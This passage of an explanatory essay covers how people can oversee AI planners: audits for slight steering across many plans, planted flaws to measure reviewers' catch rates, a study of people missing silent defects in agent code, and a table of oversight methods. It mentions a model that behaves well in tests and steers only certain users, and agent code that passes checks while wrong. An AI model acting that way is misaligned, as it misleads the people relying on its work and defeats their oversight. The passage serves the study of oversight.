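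A town that writes three plans a year would need 520 years to collect 1,560. An auditor could instead combine plans from many towns or have the planner write thousands of plans for invented towns. Invented towns allow a fairer test because the auditor can swap the suppliers' names and leave everything else unchanged. Farquhar and colleagues used a similar method to expose the hidden signals in the loan setting. When they changed only the applicants' nationality, the ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply.

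The auditor has to know what to count, because counting suppliers' names, for example, would miss a planner that writes delivery requirements only one firm can meet. Testing many features creates false alarms, since about one in 20 harmless ones will look suspicious at the 5 per cent level. A planner might also behave well in tests and steer only certain users, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues did, so audits should include real plans too.

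### Testing the reviewers

Reviewers may not know how many flaws they miss. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people each completed six programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was wrong but passed the basic checks provided. The researchers had told participants that these checks didn't cover everything.

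Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix one, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, at 4.30 compared with 4.12 in the first half of the experiment and 4.22 compared with 3.94 in the second.

Participants went beyond the required check of the code in 65 of the 71 cases, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that could reveal the defect. In five of those 35, they didn't recognise what the evidence meant. For example, one program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the example provided would not show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught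 the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

Feedback may have helped. Participants learned how their solutions had done after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. Their checks became more relevant but not more frequent. Practice could also explain some of the improvement. The tasks were short, and their success rates ranged from 8 to 75 per cent.

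Reviewers' confidence sometimes indicates how likely they are to be right. In the debate experiments by Carro and colleagues, judges were right 61.3 per cent of the time overall, but 75.0 per cent when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. An organisation therefore can't tell how well its own reviewers' confidence predicts their accuracy until it compares their judgements with known answers.

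Planting flaws in plans creates test cases with known answers. Someone takes plans that experts consider sound and adds a flaw to some of them, such as a closing time that is too early or a missing source of backup power. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes a good way to check that such flaws are real, using designs for machine learning experiments. A person picks the sounder of the original and altered designs without knowing which is which. The researchers then reveal the flaw, and the person judges whether it was valid and consequential.

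The town would mix these plans into the reviewer's ordinary work and withdraw them before anyone acted on them. Suppose she catches 30 of 50 flawed plans and rejects 4 of 50 sound ones. Her estimated false rejection rate is 8 per cent. Her estimated catch rate is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of about 46 to 74 per cent. With only ten flawed plans and the same catch rate, that range would be about 30 to 90 per cent.

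The estimate also depends on which flaws people plant. The first errors Litvak planted were so obvious that AI systems found them easily, and nobody knows how closely the later ones resemble the errors in real papers. The town should plant omissions and hidden steering as well as plain mistakes.

Planting flaws regularly may also keep reviewers alert. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence that the effect of seeing a failure fades quickly.

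The table matches each method to the failure it addresses.

| Method | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations that allow verification | Claims the reviewer can't judge | Good for mazes and factual questions, little for whole plans | Doesn't reveal missing options |
| Thinking before seeing the advice | Accepting advice too easily | Clear gains when the AI is wrong | Takes time and may lead people to reject good advice |
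| AI critics | Mistakes in the text | The best found 71 of 100 planted errors | Misses omissions and shares the planner's mistakes |
| Debate | False beliefs held by the reviewer | Raised accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent | Judges are still often wrong |
| MONA | Early steps that set up later rewards | Worked in three simple settings | Loses good steps that overseers can't foresee |
| Staged execution | Wrong predictions about people and places | Calculations for an invented town | Takes weeks and misses rare harms |
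| Audits | Slight steering across many plans | Calculation, plus a similar test on loan decisions | Can need thousands of plans |
| Planted flaws | Reviewers who don't know what they miss | Measures both error rates directly | Real flaws may be different |
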